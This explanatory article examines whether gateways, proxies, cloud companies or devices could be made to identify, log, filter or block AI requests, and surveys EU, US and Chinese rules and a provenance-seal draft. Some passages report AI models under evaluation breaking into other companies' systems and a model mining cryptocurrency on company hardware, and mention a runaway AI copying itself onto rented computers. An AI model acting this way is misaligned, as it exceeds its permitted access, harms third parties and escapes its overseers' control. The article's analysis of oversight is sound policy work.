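# Mandated inference intermediaries as enforcement points for AI regulation

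## What is an inference intermediary, and where could it sit?

An inference intermediary is a party between the companies that run AI models and the businesses or people that use them, and it can identify, log, filter or block users' requests. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Some researchers and commentators want the law to give intermediaries enforcement duties, much as it already requires banks to check who their customers are and pharmacists to check prescriptions.

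Inference intermediaries are proposed to address a gap in the best-known legal thresholds for powerful AI, which count the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these thresholds attach no obligation to inference, although a model can become much more capable after training ends. A system that samples many answers and picks the best, reasons at greater length, or works in a loop with outside tools can outperform the same model answering once. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. Misuse also happens at inference, where the same trained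 model answers both legitimate and harmful requests.

### One request, from phone to model and back

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chain buys access to a model through the cloud company that already hosts its website and databases, rather than training or running one itself.

1. A customer types a question: may she take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets? Her phone sends the text to the pharmacy's server.
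2. The pharmacy's software wraps the question in a longer prompt, with standing instructions (answer only questions about medicines, send emergencies to a doctor) and perhaps her list of prescriptions.
3. The software sends the prompt out through an API, the interface through which one company's program sends requests to a model and receives answers. An access key, a long secret string, goes with it and shows which account to bill.
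4. The cloud company, acting as a reseller, checks the key, counts the use and forwards the prompt to the company that runs the model.
5. That company performs the inference and sends the answer back.
6. The answer returns by the same route, and the pharmacy's software may check it before the customer reads it.

The pharmacy is the deployer, the business or person that uses a model in a product or service. The company in step 5 is the model provider, which runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. The customer is the end user. Ansari stresses that this separation of roles is new to the inference stage, and that any of the parties may break the rules. A user may try to trick the chatbot, a deployer may misstate which model it is running, and someone who retrains a downloaded copy of a model may remove its safeguards.

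One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and notes that Google alone is a cloud company, a data supplier, a model developer and a deployer. For that reason, it recommends regulating by role. In the pharmacy's case, if the cloud company runs its own copy of the model, steps 4 and 5 merge. The cloud company is then the model provider, and no other company handles the request between it and the pharmacy. If the pharmacy instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own hardware, steps 3 to 5 take place on the pharmacy's own machines and no outside party handles the request.

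### Six places for a checkpoint

Encryption mostly determines what a checkpoint can observe. Nearly all of this traffic travels under TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The two computers at the ends of a connection agree on secret keys, so a machine that only carries traffic between them cannot read it. But TLS protects one connection at a time, and a request may cross several. Email works the same way, and the measurement study *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) calls each connection a hop. A message goes from the sender's mail program to an outgoing server, then to a receiving server, then to the reader. A cloud filtering service can also receive the message before the mailbox provider does. Every server at the end of a hop can read the messages it receives, unless the sender has also encrypted the messages themselves.

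An independent proxy for AI requests would sit where that mail filter sits. The deployer's software stores the API's address in its settings. If the deployer replaces that address with the proxy's, the pharmacy's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts the prompt, processes it, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. An ordinary proxy cannot filter text it cannot read. Without decrypting the traffic, it could record the addresses at either end, the time and the volume of traffic, but normally not the access key or the model's name, which are encrypted. So even recording who called which model requires cooperation from someone at one end of the connection.

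| Place | Can it read prompts and answers? | Whom can it identify? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | Yes | The account holder, which may be only the reseller |
| Cloud company renting out machines | Not without access to the customer's software and data | The company renting the machines |
| Cloud company reselling a model | Yes | The pharmacy |
| Independent proxy | Yes, after decrypting | The pharmacy; its customers only if the pharmacy passes on their identities |
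| Deployer's own gateway | Yes | Staff and logged-in customers |
| Internet access network | No; it has addresses, times and volumes | The subscriber who pays for the line |
| User's device | Yes, for that device | Usually the owner |

The provider's servers are the baseline for judging any intermediary, although they are not strictly one themselves because the path ends there. The provider already has the text in readable form, so an extra party has to add something the provider lacks, such as independence from the provider, a single set of records covering several providers, or a presence in the country when the provider is abroad.

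Cloud companies take up two rows of the table because they run two different businesses. In the first, they rent out machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell training from inference and measure how much computation a customer used. Finer detail, such as which data went into a training run, would require direct access to the customer's code and data. The paper's proposal concerns a small number of firms working with very large amounts of computing power. It excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, though the paper adds that the same capacities could help governments that wanted to regulate those services too. In the second business, cloud companies resell access to ready-made models, as the pharmacy's supplier does. The encrypted connection ends on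 the reseller's servers, and the reseller handles every prompt.

The internet access network has the widest reach but the least visibility into content. It can block a provider's address for every subscriber, but it cannot distinguish the ibuprofen question from a request for help with a poison, because both appear as encrypted traffic to the same destination. An employer can overcome this on machines it owns by installing a certificate that makes them trust the company's own inspection point. This requires control of the device and in effect turns the network into an endpoint.

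Software on the user's device could read text before encryption and after decryption, so it could inspect requests to any service, including a model running on the device itself. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, expected regulators to turn to this point of control. File-sharing networks were removing the central companies that courts could hold responsible, which left software developers, whom the law might require to write programs that could be recalled or altered after installation. Zittrain called these intermediaries "less palatable" than the old ones. The description fits a checkpoint on the device, which would sit inside the user's property and could cover far more than AI.

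An operator near the user can know who is asking and why, but only for its own traffic. One near the provider handles requests from thousands of businesses, with little more than account names to identify who sent them. If someone spread a harmful project over ten chatbots run by different deployers, each deployer would have only one innocuous-looking fragment. The provider might hold all ten, but under different API keys, with nothing to show that they came from one person.

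### Five functions

"Monitoring" or "oversight" at the checkpoint covers at least five activities that need different information and cause different harms when they go wrong, though proposals often treat them as one.

Identifying the customer means tying a request to a real person or company. Existing know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing deal with large clients who commit to long jobs. Ansari notes that they fit inference badly, because inference requests are small, arrive in huge numbers, and often come from programs. Checking the pharmacy's registration papers once, when it opens an account, is feasible, but only the pharmacy could cheaply check the identity of the woman with the blood pressure tablets each time she asks something.

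A metadata log records who called which model, when and how much, without the text. A content log stores the prompts and answers. Suppliers need most of the metadata to bill customers, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that cloud companies already measure their customers' consumption because they charge for it. If the pharmacy sends a prompt listing a named patient's medicines, the content log stores that list, while the metadata log shows that the pharmacy's account used a certain model at 14:02.

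Filtering means judging a request or an answer as it passes and, if necessary, blocking or changing it. This can be done without storing the text. Content logging means storing the text, which doesn't require judging it, so a law could require either without the other. Filtering has to happen in the seconds before the customer gets a reply, which is too little time for a person to review the text, but an investigator can review a log later.

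Cutting off access means refusing to serve a customer at all. It works quickly, and Curl and Rozenshtein compare it to a bank freezing an account, in contrast to export controls on chips, which take time to have an effect. It also depends on identifying customers, because someone who can open a new account under another name loses little time.

### Gateways that companies already run

Companies already install this kind of software, usually called a "proxy" or "gateway", for their own reasons. Langfuse's *What is an LLM gateway?*, a guide from a company that sells such tools, describes a layer to which an application sends all its requests in one format. The gateway translates them for each provider, applies policies and returns the response. Companies use gateways to reach several providers through one connection, to switch providers when one goes down, and to control costs. Cloudflare,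 a large network services company, explained its own product by saying that developers wanted more visibility and control than the providers gave them.

The commercial products cover all five functions, though not always together. Workato's *Model Gateway* issues separate access keys to each team or project and can revoke one without affecting the others, which is a small-scale form of identification and cutting off. WSO2's *API Platform AI Gateway* offers "guardrails" that check, filter or rewrite content before it reaches the model or returns to the application. Langfuse sells a gateway that logs traffic without filtering it. Its *What is an AI gateway?* advertises cost tracking and an audit trail across all model traffic, and lists guardrails among the features not yet offered.

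Ansari's survey of twenty governance mechanisms at the inference stage found that fifteen already rely on commercial technology that a major provider has in production. This readiness assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low to medium capability, and Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state acting as deployer. Vendors developed commercial gateways for cooperative deployers. The pharmacy that buys one wants it to work, sets the rules, reads the logs, and can switch it off.

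A legal mandate would leave the software largely unchanged but change whom its operator answers to. The state would decide what the gateway must catch, and the pharmacy would become one of the parties being monitored. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on private firms that regulators turn into enforcers, describes this pattern in other industries, where the firm must reserve a contractual right to inspect the companies it deals with and must pressure or punish them when it finds violations. This helps understaffed regulators a good deal, but the article warns that a badly designed scheme gives the enforcing firm broad authority without accountability.

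How far the operator's loyalty shifts depends mainly on who gets the records. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases a cloud company should release its records only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant, and that reporting should be compulsory only in cases like a very large training run. A gateway operator under the warrant rule would still be mainly the pharmacy's supplier, but one that had to report suspicious prompts without being asked would be closer to an inspector paid by the pharmacy.

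### When should the law conscript a gatekeeper?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, coined the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. The article focused on accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The strategy is possible because the wrongdoer needs something the gatekeeper controls, such as a signature or an account. Kraakman gives four conditions under which the strategy is sensible. Zittrain later applied them to the internet, and they work equally well for AI requests.

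For a gatekeeper to be justified, the misconduct must be serious and punishing the people who commit it must be impracticable. Prescription forgery by people dependent on opioids meets both conditions. The threat of prosecution does little to deter them and the police cannot watch every forger, so the law turns to the pharmacist. A pharmacy that cheats its insurers does not meet them, because it has premises, money and a licence to lose, and the authorities can pursue it directly. Similarly, a gatekeeper adds little when a registered company misuses an AI model, because ordinary fines can reach the company. An anonymous account holder in another country is harder to punish. In *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, Mann gives this kind of anonymity as one reason why remedies against end users work less well online.

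Private incentives to police must also be too weak. A bank that bears the loss when a thief uses a stolen card will look for card fraud without a legal requirement. Money laundering costs the same bank nothing, and the launderer may be a profitable customer, so governments had to impose the checks. Mann was sceptical of intermediary liability for viruses, spam, phishing and hacking for this reason, since intermediaries were already working hard on those problems without it. The popularity of commercial gateways does not show that private incentives are sufficient for AI. A pharmacy has good reason to stop its staff pasting patient records into a chatbot, but little reason to search for its own violations.

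Next, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Prescription rules work fairly well because every pharmacy applies the same rule and few people can make the tablets at home. If a street dealer sells the same tablets outside, a pharmacist's refusal stops only customers unwilling to buy from him. Mann liked payment companies as gatekeepers because there were few of them and illicit merchants had trouble finding another way to get paid. The opposite was true of peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005 with no practical effect on the spread or use of such software.

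Kraakman describes gatekeepers who "can and will" prevent misconduct, and their willingness deserves as much attention as their ability. A pharmacist who asks no questions sells more pills. A gateway company has a similar incentive to be lax when its customers pay it and can leave for a less strict competitor.

Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A pharmacist checks a form with a handful of fields and can telephone the doctor, and a bank compares a payment with the customer's history. A prompt filter has to interpret free conversation. Kraakman distinguished three gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to supervise subtle behaviour. When somebody asks a chatbot what dose of a sedative would kill an adult,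 the question may come from a nurse, a novelist or a person planning a murder. Telling them apart requires a chaperone's knowledge of the person. An independent proxy has the full text and an account number, so it knows roughly as much about the person as a bouncer would.

The form of the rule also affects the cost. In two American defamation cases from the 1990s involving online services, one court treated CompuServe leniently because it believed the company did no screening, while another held Prodigy to a stricter standard because the company screened what its users posted. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might respond by screening less. A statute soon displaced that ruling, but any AI law that made operators responsible for what they missed when screening would create the same incentive to screen less.

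Kraakman also considered how gatekeeping harms innocent third parties, such as a patient in real pain whom a nervous pharmacist turns away. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that this tradition still treats the people subject to gatekeeping mainly as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights, including privacy and freedom of expression. The objection is stronger for chatbots than for pharmacies, because a checkpoint that logs content keeps a copy of what a user asked even when it allows the request, while a pharmacist who fills a prescription delays the patient by a few minutes.

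## What has been proposed, and what does the law already require?

The most detailed proposals would regulate companies that rent out computing power, without regulating individual prompts. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) asked the US government to make these companies check their customers as banks do. They were responding to a gap in export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips over the internet, and no law required US cloud companies to verify who was renting.

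They preferred checks to a ban on Chinese cloud customers. A cloud company can stop its service at any moment, but nobody can call back an exported chip. They thought a ban would make American companies lose market share while Chinese firms built up their own supply or rented elsewhere.

Under one proposal, a cloud company would use its billing records to add up the arithmetic operations each customer used. Customers above a threshold would have to prove their identity. The company would keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile specified by the government. The threshold would need regular revision as training grew more efficient. Cloud companies would also have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise split one large job among several of them and stay under the threshold at each.

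The pharmacy with the chatbot would never come near such a threshold. Egan and Heim wanted oversight of the development of powerful models and set inference aside, though they said that oversight of deployment might become a policy tool later. In a footnote that does bear on inference, they say that if cloud companies made sure their customers were real legal entities, a runaway AI system would find it harder to rent computers and copy itself onto them.

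### Four jobs for the cloud company

A year later Heim and colleagues, again including Egan, proposed four roles for cloud companies. As a securer, the company would protect models from theft. As a record keeper, it would store enough information about customers' use of its machines for investigators to trace an incident to a real company. As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and, for instance, whether a system they were running had the licence the law required. As an enforcer, it would withhold computing power from customers who broke the rules. The examples of enforcement go well beyond training, such as refusing to run an unlicensed model or switching off a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

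Their main reason is that regulators depend on AI companies' own reports, and companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the 2023 US executive order provided practical ways to check these reports, such as random inspections. The authors cite airlines and telephone companies as precedents for using private firms. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding, and some countries require telephone companies to retain data on their customers' activities.

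Heim and colleagues concede that customers could disguise one kind of workload as another, or move to countries with laxer rules unless many governments took part. Cloud providers are also not always independent of the customers they would check, because much of the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's use of its own machines too, but the company would then be verifying itself, and somebody else would have to check its figures.

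*From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper that builds on both proposals, applies the idea to influence campaigns and cyber operations that stay below the level at which international law clearly responds. It covers access to AI and its deployment as well as training. Cloud companies would identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend particular customers. Their duties would grow with the severity of the harm, what the company knew and how much control it had over the customer. According to the paper, international law does not bind the companies directly, so governments would have to impose the duties through regulation.

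### A signature on every answer

Justin Flores, an education technology developer and the founder of Himalogic, focuses on the other end of the path, where the answer leaves the model provider. In *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, an August 2026 article on the internet-industry site CircleID, he criticizes legislators for listing what chatbots must not do without giving anyone a way to check an answer before it arrives. He recommends following the example of email, where mail companies built sender checks and spam filtering into the delivery system.

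The technical design is in Flores's *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If the pharmacy and its provider both used the protocol, a request would go like this:

1. The pharmacy's software generates a long random number and sends it along with the prompt.
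2. The provider computes a hash of the request as it arrived. A hash is a short string that comes out differently if anyone has altered even one character.
3. The provider generates the answer and signs it with a secret key. The signature covers the exact bytes of the answer, the names of the provider and the model, the time, the hash and the random number. Flores calls this signature the provenance seal.
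4. The pharmacy's software looks up the provider in the serving register, a signed list that gives each provider's authorised addresses, its models and the public keys that match its secret ones.
5. The software uses the public key to check the seal, and confirms that the address, the model name and the random number are the ones it expected.

The random number stops anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one. Many chatbots display an answer word by word, before the provider has a complete text to sign, so the design uses two seals for them. The first comes at the start and covers everything except the text, which lets the software reject the wrong provider before showing a word. The second comes at the end and covers the text as well.

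Each part of Flores's design has a counterpart in email. The seal corresponds to DKIM, a signature that a mail server adds under its domain's name. The register corresponds to SPF, a published list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. Each provider also declares whether it seals every answer, which corresponds to DMARC, a published policy for handling mail that fails those checks. If a provider declares that it does, an answer without a seal is invalid, so an attacker gains nothing by removing the seal. The provider also publishes a hash of its public keys under its own domain, so a thief who stole the register's signing key could not forge an entry without controlling that domain too.

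A valid seal shows that whoever holds the provider's key claimed that a named model produced these bytes at about this time, but it does not show that the named model ran. Flores gives the example of a router, a service that forwards requests to different models, which swaps in a cheaper model and charges for the expensive one. The pharmacy would notice because the router could not produce the seal of the expensive model's provider. If the provider itself made the swap, it could sign the false name and the seal would still be valid, though the pharmacy would then hold lasting evidence of the lie.

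This falls well short of what the CircleID article proposes. The article's most pressing case is a chatbot that encourages a child to confide in it rather than in their parents. Software that checked seals could confirm which company had sent that message, but not whether the message was manipulative. The draft leaves open what the recipient does with the result, and it contains no rules for judging content. It also reverses the know-your-customer idea, because it gives the customer a way to identify the supplier and does nothing to identify users.

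The design is even hard to combine with a filtering intermediary. Flores treats intermediaries as possible cheats, because one that can read the request could replace the pharmacy's question, and the provider would then honestly seal an answer to something the pharmacy never asked. The hash in step 2 exposes this. But gateways often add instructions to prompts for ordinary reasons, so under the draft a mismatch produces a report and the software can still accept the answer. The draft does not allow the same leeway for answers. If a filter softened one sentence, the seal would break, and the deployer would have to trust the filter about what the model had written.

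Flores proposes two conditions rather than a general mandate. One would apply to companies selling inference to the government, the other to AI services that minors can reach. A handful of large mail companies made their protocols nearly universal by requiring them from anyone who wanted to reach their users, and Flores hopes governments can do the same with these conditions. The procurement condition looks weaker than the email precedent, because a provider could seal only the answers it sends to government offices. The condition about minors would cover much more, perhaps more than Flores admits, because children can open almost any public chatbot.

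The article discloses that its author wrote the draft and an open-source implementation of it, and so has a direct interest in this kind of infrastructure. The draft has no official standing. Flores posted an earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), days before the current one, under a name that turned out to be taken. The IETF's page for that version lists it as an individual's document outside any of the IETF's publication streams. The current version expires on 8 February 2027 unless Flores renews it.

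None of these proposals would place an independent company between users and the model and require it to read or filter prompts. The proposal by Heim and colleagues comes closest in power, since the cloud company could shut a customer down, but it would normally judge whole systems rather than individual requests. Flores's proposal comes closest in position. The CircleID article mentions a stronger version in which the party that stops harmful answers would work for the user rather than the provider. Flores calls this a duty of loyalty, as opposed to the ordinary duty not to cause harm, and sets it aside because American lawmakers are far from discussing it.

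### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the clearest logging duty in Western law, though it doesn't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some that are part of regulated products. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months (law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission website). Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, and data protection law can override them.

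The Act's "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, which may not be the company that runs the model. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the software firm is the tool's provider and the employer is the deployer. Neither six-month rule mentions prompts or answers, and a log of events can be closer to a metadata log than a content log. The articles give no role to a third party that only carries the requests. An employer whose traffic ran through an outside gateway would have to check its contract to see whether the gateway's logs were under its control.

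These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that companies will follow. National enforcement bodies gained their powers in August 2026 as planned, but they cannot penalise anyone for failing to keep these logs until the new dates.

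### American rules on who may rent computing power

The United States came close to adopting something like Egan and Heim's scheme. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud companies to run a written identification programme for foreign customers. Before opening an account, a company would have to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times. The same checks would apply to anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer. The company would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

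Unlike Egan and Heim, the Department set no minimum amount of computing for these identity checks, so they would apply even to a foreign student renting one small server or a person on a free trial. Americans are exempt, but a company can only know who is exempt by asking everyone. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a cloud company could avoid the standard procedure by running an approved programme that looked for warning signs and investigated only suspicious accounts. The firm also says the Commerce Secretary could order cloud companies to cut off a particular foreign person or restrict access from an entire country.

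The rule would largely miss purchases like the pharmacy's. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", so a company renting machines to someone who runs an open-weight model would fall under it, while a company selling answers from a ready-made model probably would not. Gateways might be an exception. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at Fenwick, read the definition as including proxy services. If that reading extended to AI gateways, their operators would have to identify foreign customers but would not have to look at what those customers sent.

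*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The rule was still a proposal in May 2026, and one of the two executive orders behind it is no longer in force. The rule is also missing from a summary of the Department's latest regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This is weak evidence that the Department has dropped the rule, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

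Export licences have also introduced customer checks. When the Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began to consider sales of certain chips to China case by case, it made the sales conditional on exporters requiring the final recipients to vet their own customers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the vetting is meant to prevent people on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries from using the chips remotely.

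Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. Roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that level. The rule counts data centres that work as a single unit together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

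BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule closes much of the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023, but it does so by regulating the chip seller. Everyone in the chain has to know where the customer is headquartered and how much capacity it uses, but not what it asks a model.

### Chatbot bills and self-checking

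State legislators have paid more attention to what chatbots say, especially to children. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and sorts them by the duties they would impose, such as age checks, harm detection and independent audits. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, would require age checks, prohibit some content for minors and restrict features that prolong use. The tracker does not list an audit requirement for it. Washington's HB 2225 forbids manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged and, according to the CircleID article, leaves each operator to judge whether its own model complies. Four other states have passed similar measures.

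California took a similar approach in SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Outsiders see what the developers have written and submitted.

| Rule | Stage | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Companies keep their own logs; national authorities can ask for them |
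| US cloud identification rule | Still a proposal in May 2026 | Verify foreign customers | The cloud company checks customers; the Commerce Department checks the company |
| US remote-access export rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Get a licence before supplying certain data centres | The exporter checks the data centre; BIS decides on the licence |
| Washington HB 2225 | Passed | Avoid manipulative engagement techniques with minors | The operator |
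| Michigan SB 760 | Passed one chamber | Check ages and limit content for minors | The operator; the attorney general and private plaintiffs can sue |
| California SB 53 | Law | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The developer |

Model providers were already keeping and scanning prompts before any of these duties applied. According to its API documentation in 2025, OpenAI usually stored prompts and answers for up to thirty days to look for abuse, and approved customers could have it store none. Anthropic's published policy that year allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its automated classifiers flagged them as breaking its rules. The companies set these periods themselves and can change them. A legal duty to keep content logs would take the no-storage option away from the customers who most want it, such as hospitals and law firms.

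### Would a separate checkpoint add anything?

The argument for an outside checkpoint rests on providers judging their own conduct, and evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests they do it poorly. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, while under evaluation, had broken into the systems of three other companies. According to the CircleID article, the earliest break-in dated from April, and Anthropic went through its logs only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The records had gone unread on Anthropic's servers for about three months. Flores contrasts this with an incident at Alibaba, where a model began using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency and a firewall flagged the activity before the researchers noticed anything in their training data.

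The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one Flores draws. The firewall belonged to Alibaba's own cloud division, so the separate, monitored system that helped didn't need to be run by a separate company. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that these models were still in testing and that no outside party had access to them, which is why they want legal controls on development. A proxy between the provider and the pharmacy would therefore have carried none of the traffic in which the failures occurred.

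Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, Anthropic had a good enough filter but did not apply it to its own experiments. That is a reason to distrust providers' judgement about when to use their controls, but also to doubt that a second filter on public models would catch much that the provider's own filter misses.

An outside filter has one clear technical advantage because, as Ansari notes, controls outside the model can survive retraining that removes the model's own safeguards. However, the provider can run such controls too, and it also has the account history and can suspend users. Any other party would need its own copy of every prompt, which would give thieves and investigators a second source of that data. It would also need supervision, as Flores's example of the cheating router suggests.

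An independent auditor with access to the provider's logs would provide an outside check without adding another company to the request path. An auditor would have been well placed to find the problem in Anthropic's unread transcripts, since the evidence existed but nobody had read it. But an auditor can't stop a request in progress and sees only the records the provider has kept. A checkpoint is worth the added burden mainly where harm follows so quickly from the answer that finding it a month later is useless, or where nobody can trust the provider's records, as with a foreign company beyond the regulator's reach.

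## What happened when China required filters on chatbots?

Since August 2023 Chinese law has required companies to keep forbidden content out of their chatbots' output. This is the closest existing case of mandated filtering at inference. According to an official report cited in ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026), the country had 602 million generative AI users in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The companies run the filters themselves, with no independent proxy between the user and the model. The state decides what the filters must catch, tests the services before launch and inspects them afterwards. The case is therefore good evidence of what filters do when the law requires them, but much weaker evidence of whether an outside company could operate them.

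### The 2023 Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other government departments in July 2023. The rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that use such tools only internally are exempt.

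Under the Measures, "provider" covers a company that runs a model, one that sells access through an API, and a business that builds a public chatbot on somebody else's model. The pharmacy chain and its supplier would both count as providers. Article 9 makes providers responsible as the producers of the content, so a chatbot company must answer for its chatbot's words as if it had written them.

Article 4 of the Measures prohibits chatbot output that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or spreads "fake and harmful information". Several of these categories are vague, and the Measures do not define them further.

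A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, retrain the model to correct the fault and tell the authorities. If a user uses the service illegally, the provider must take action ranging from a warning to terminating the account, keep the relevant records and report the matter. The company therefore both blocks misconduct and reports it, roles that Kraakman calls bouncer and whistleblower. The Measures impose no general duty to keep every prompt, and they forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep identifiable prompts. A provider that breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation can lose the right to offer the service.

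### Getting onto the register

Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The law calls this a filing, but it works like a licence. According to Bit Wise's explainer in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the authorities get access to a model before its release and run their own tests. The applicant also hands over its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

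Companies that offer their own models file with the CAC itself, while a business whose app calls a model already on file, as the pharmacy's would, registers with the CAC's local office and must show users the model's name and filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The paperwork has evidently not stopped companies from entering the market, although the totals do not count those that gave up or never applied.

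Supervision continues after launch. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes it as delegated enforcement, in which companies police content and the CAC polices the companies. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported publicly that the model developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. The CAC has reason to describe its own campaign as a success, but its account does show what it was asking companies to change.

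### From TC260-003 to a national standard

The Measures call for "effective measures" but don't define them. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, filled this gap in February 2024 with TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The government issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

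Neither document is binding in itself. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains that the code GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one, while TC260's own documents are technical guidance that is often a step toward a standard. A company could in theory ignore GB/T 45654-2025 and satisfy the Measures some other way. But the standard exists to support filing and registration, so the company would have to convince the same officials that it complied without relying on the standard. Bit Wise, writing about the draft, thought the standard might become binding in practice.

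The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main text requires a provider to use keywords, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) or other means to check what users type, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The provider must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others.

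The numbers that would let an inspector check these duties mostly stand in an appendix marked "for reference".

| Item | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | The same, in the reference appendix |
| General test questions | At least 2,000 | The same, in the reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse 95% or more of a sample | The same, in the reference appendix |
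| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample | The same, in the reference appendix |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | At least 90%, in the main text |
| Users who keep entering banned content | Suspend or take similar action after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces its own limit |
| Model underneath a service | Must itself be on file if it comes from another company | No such clause |

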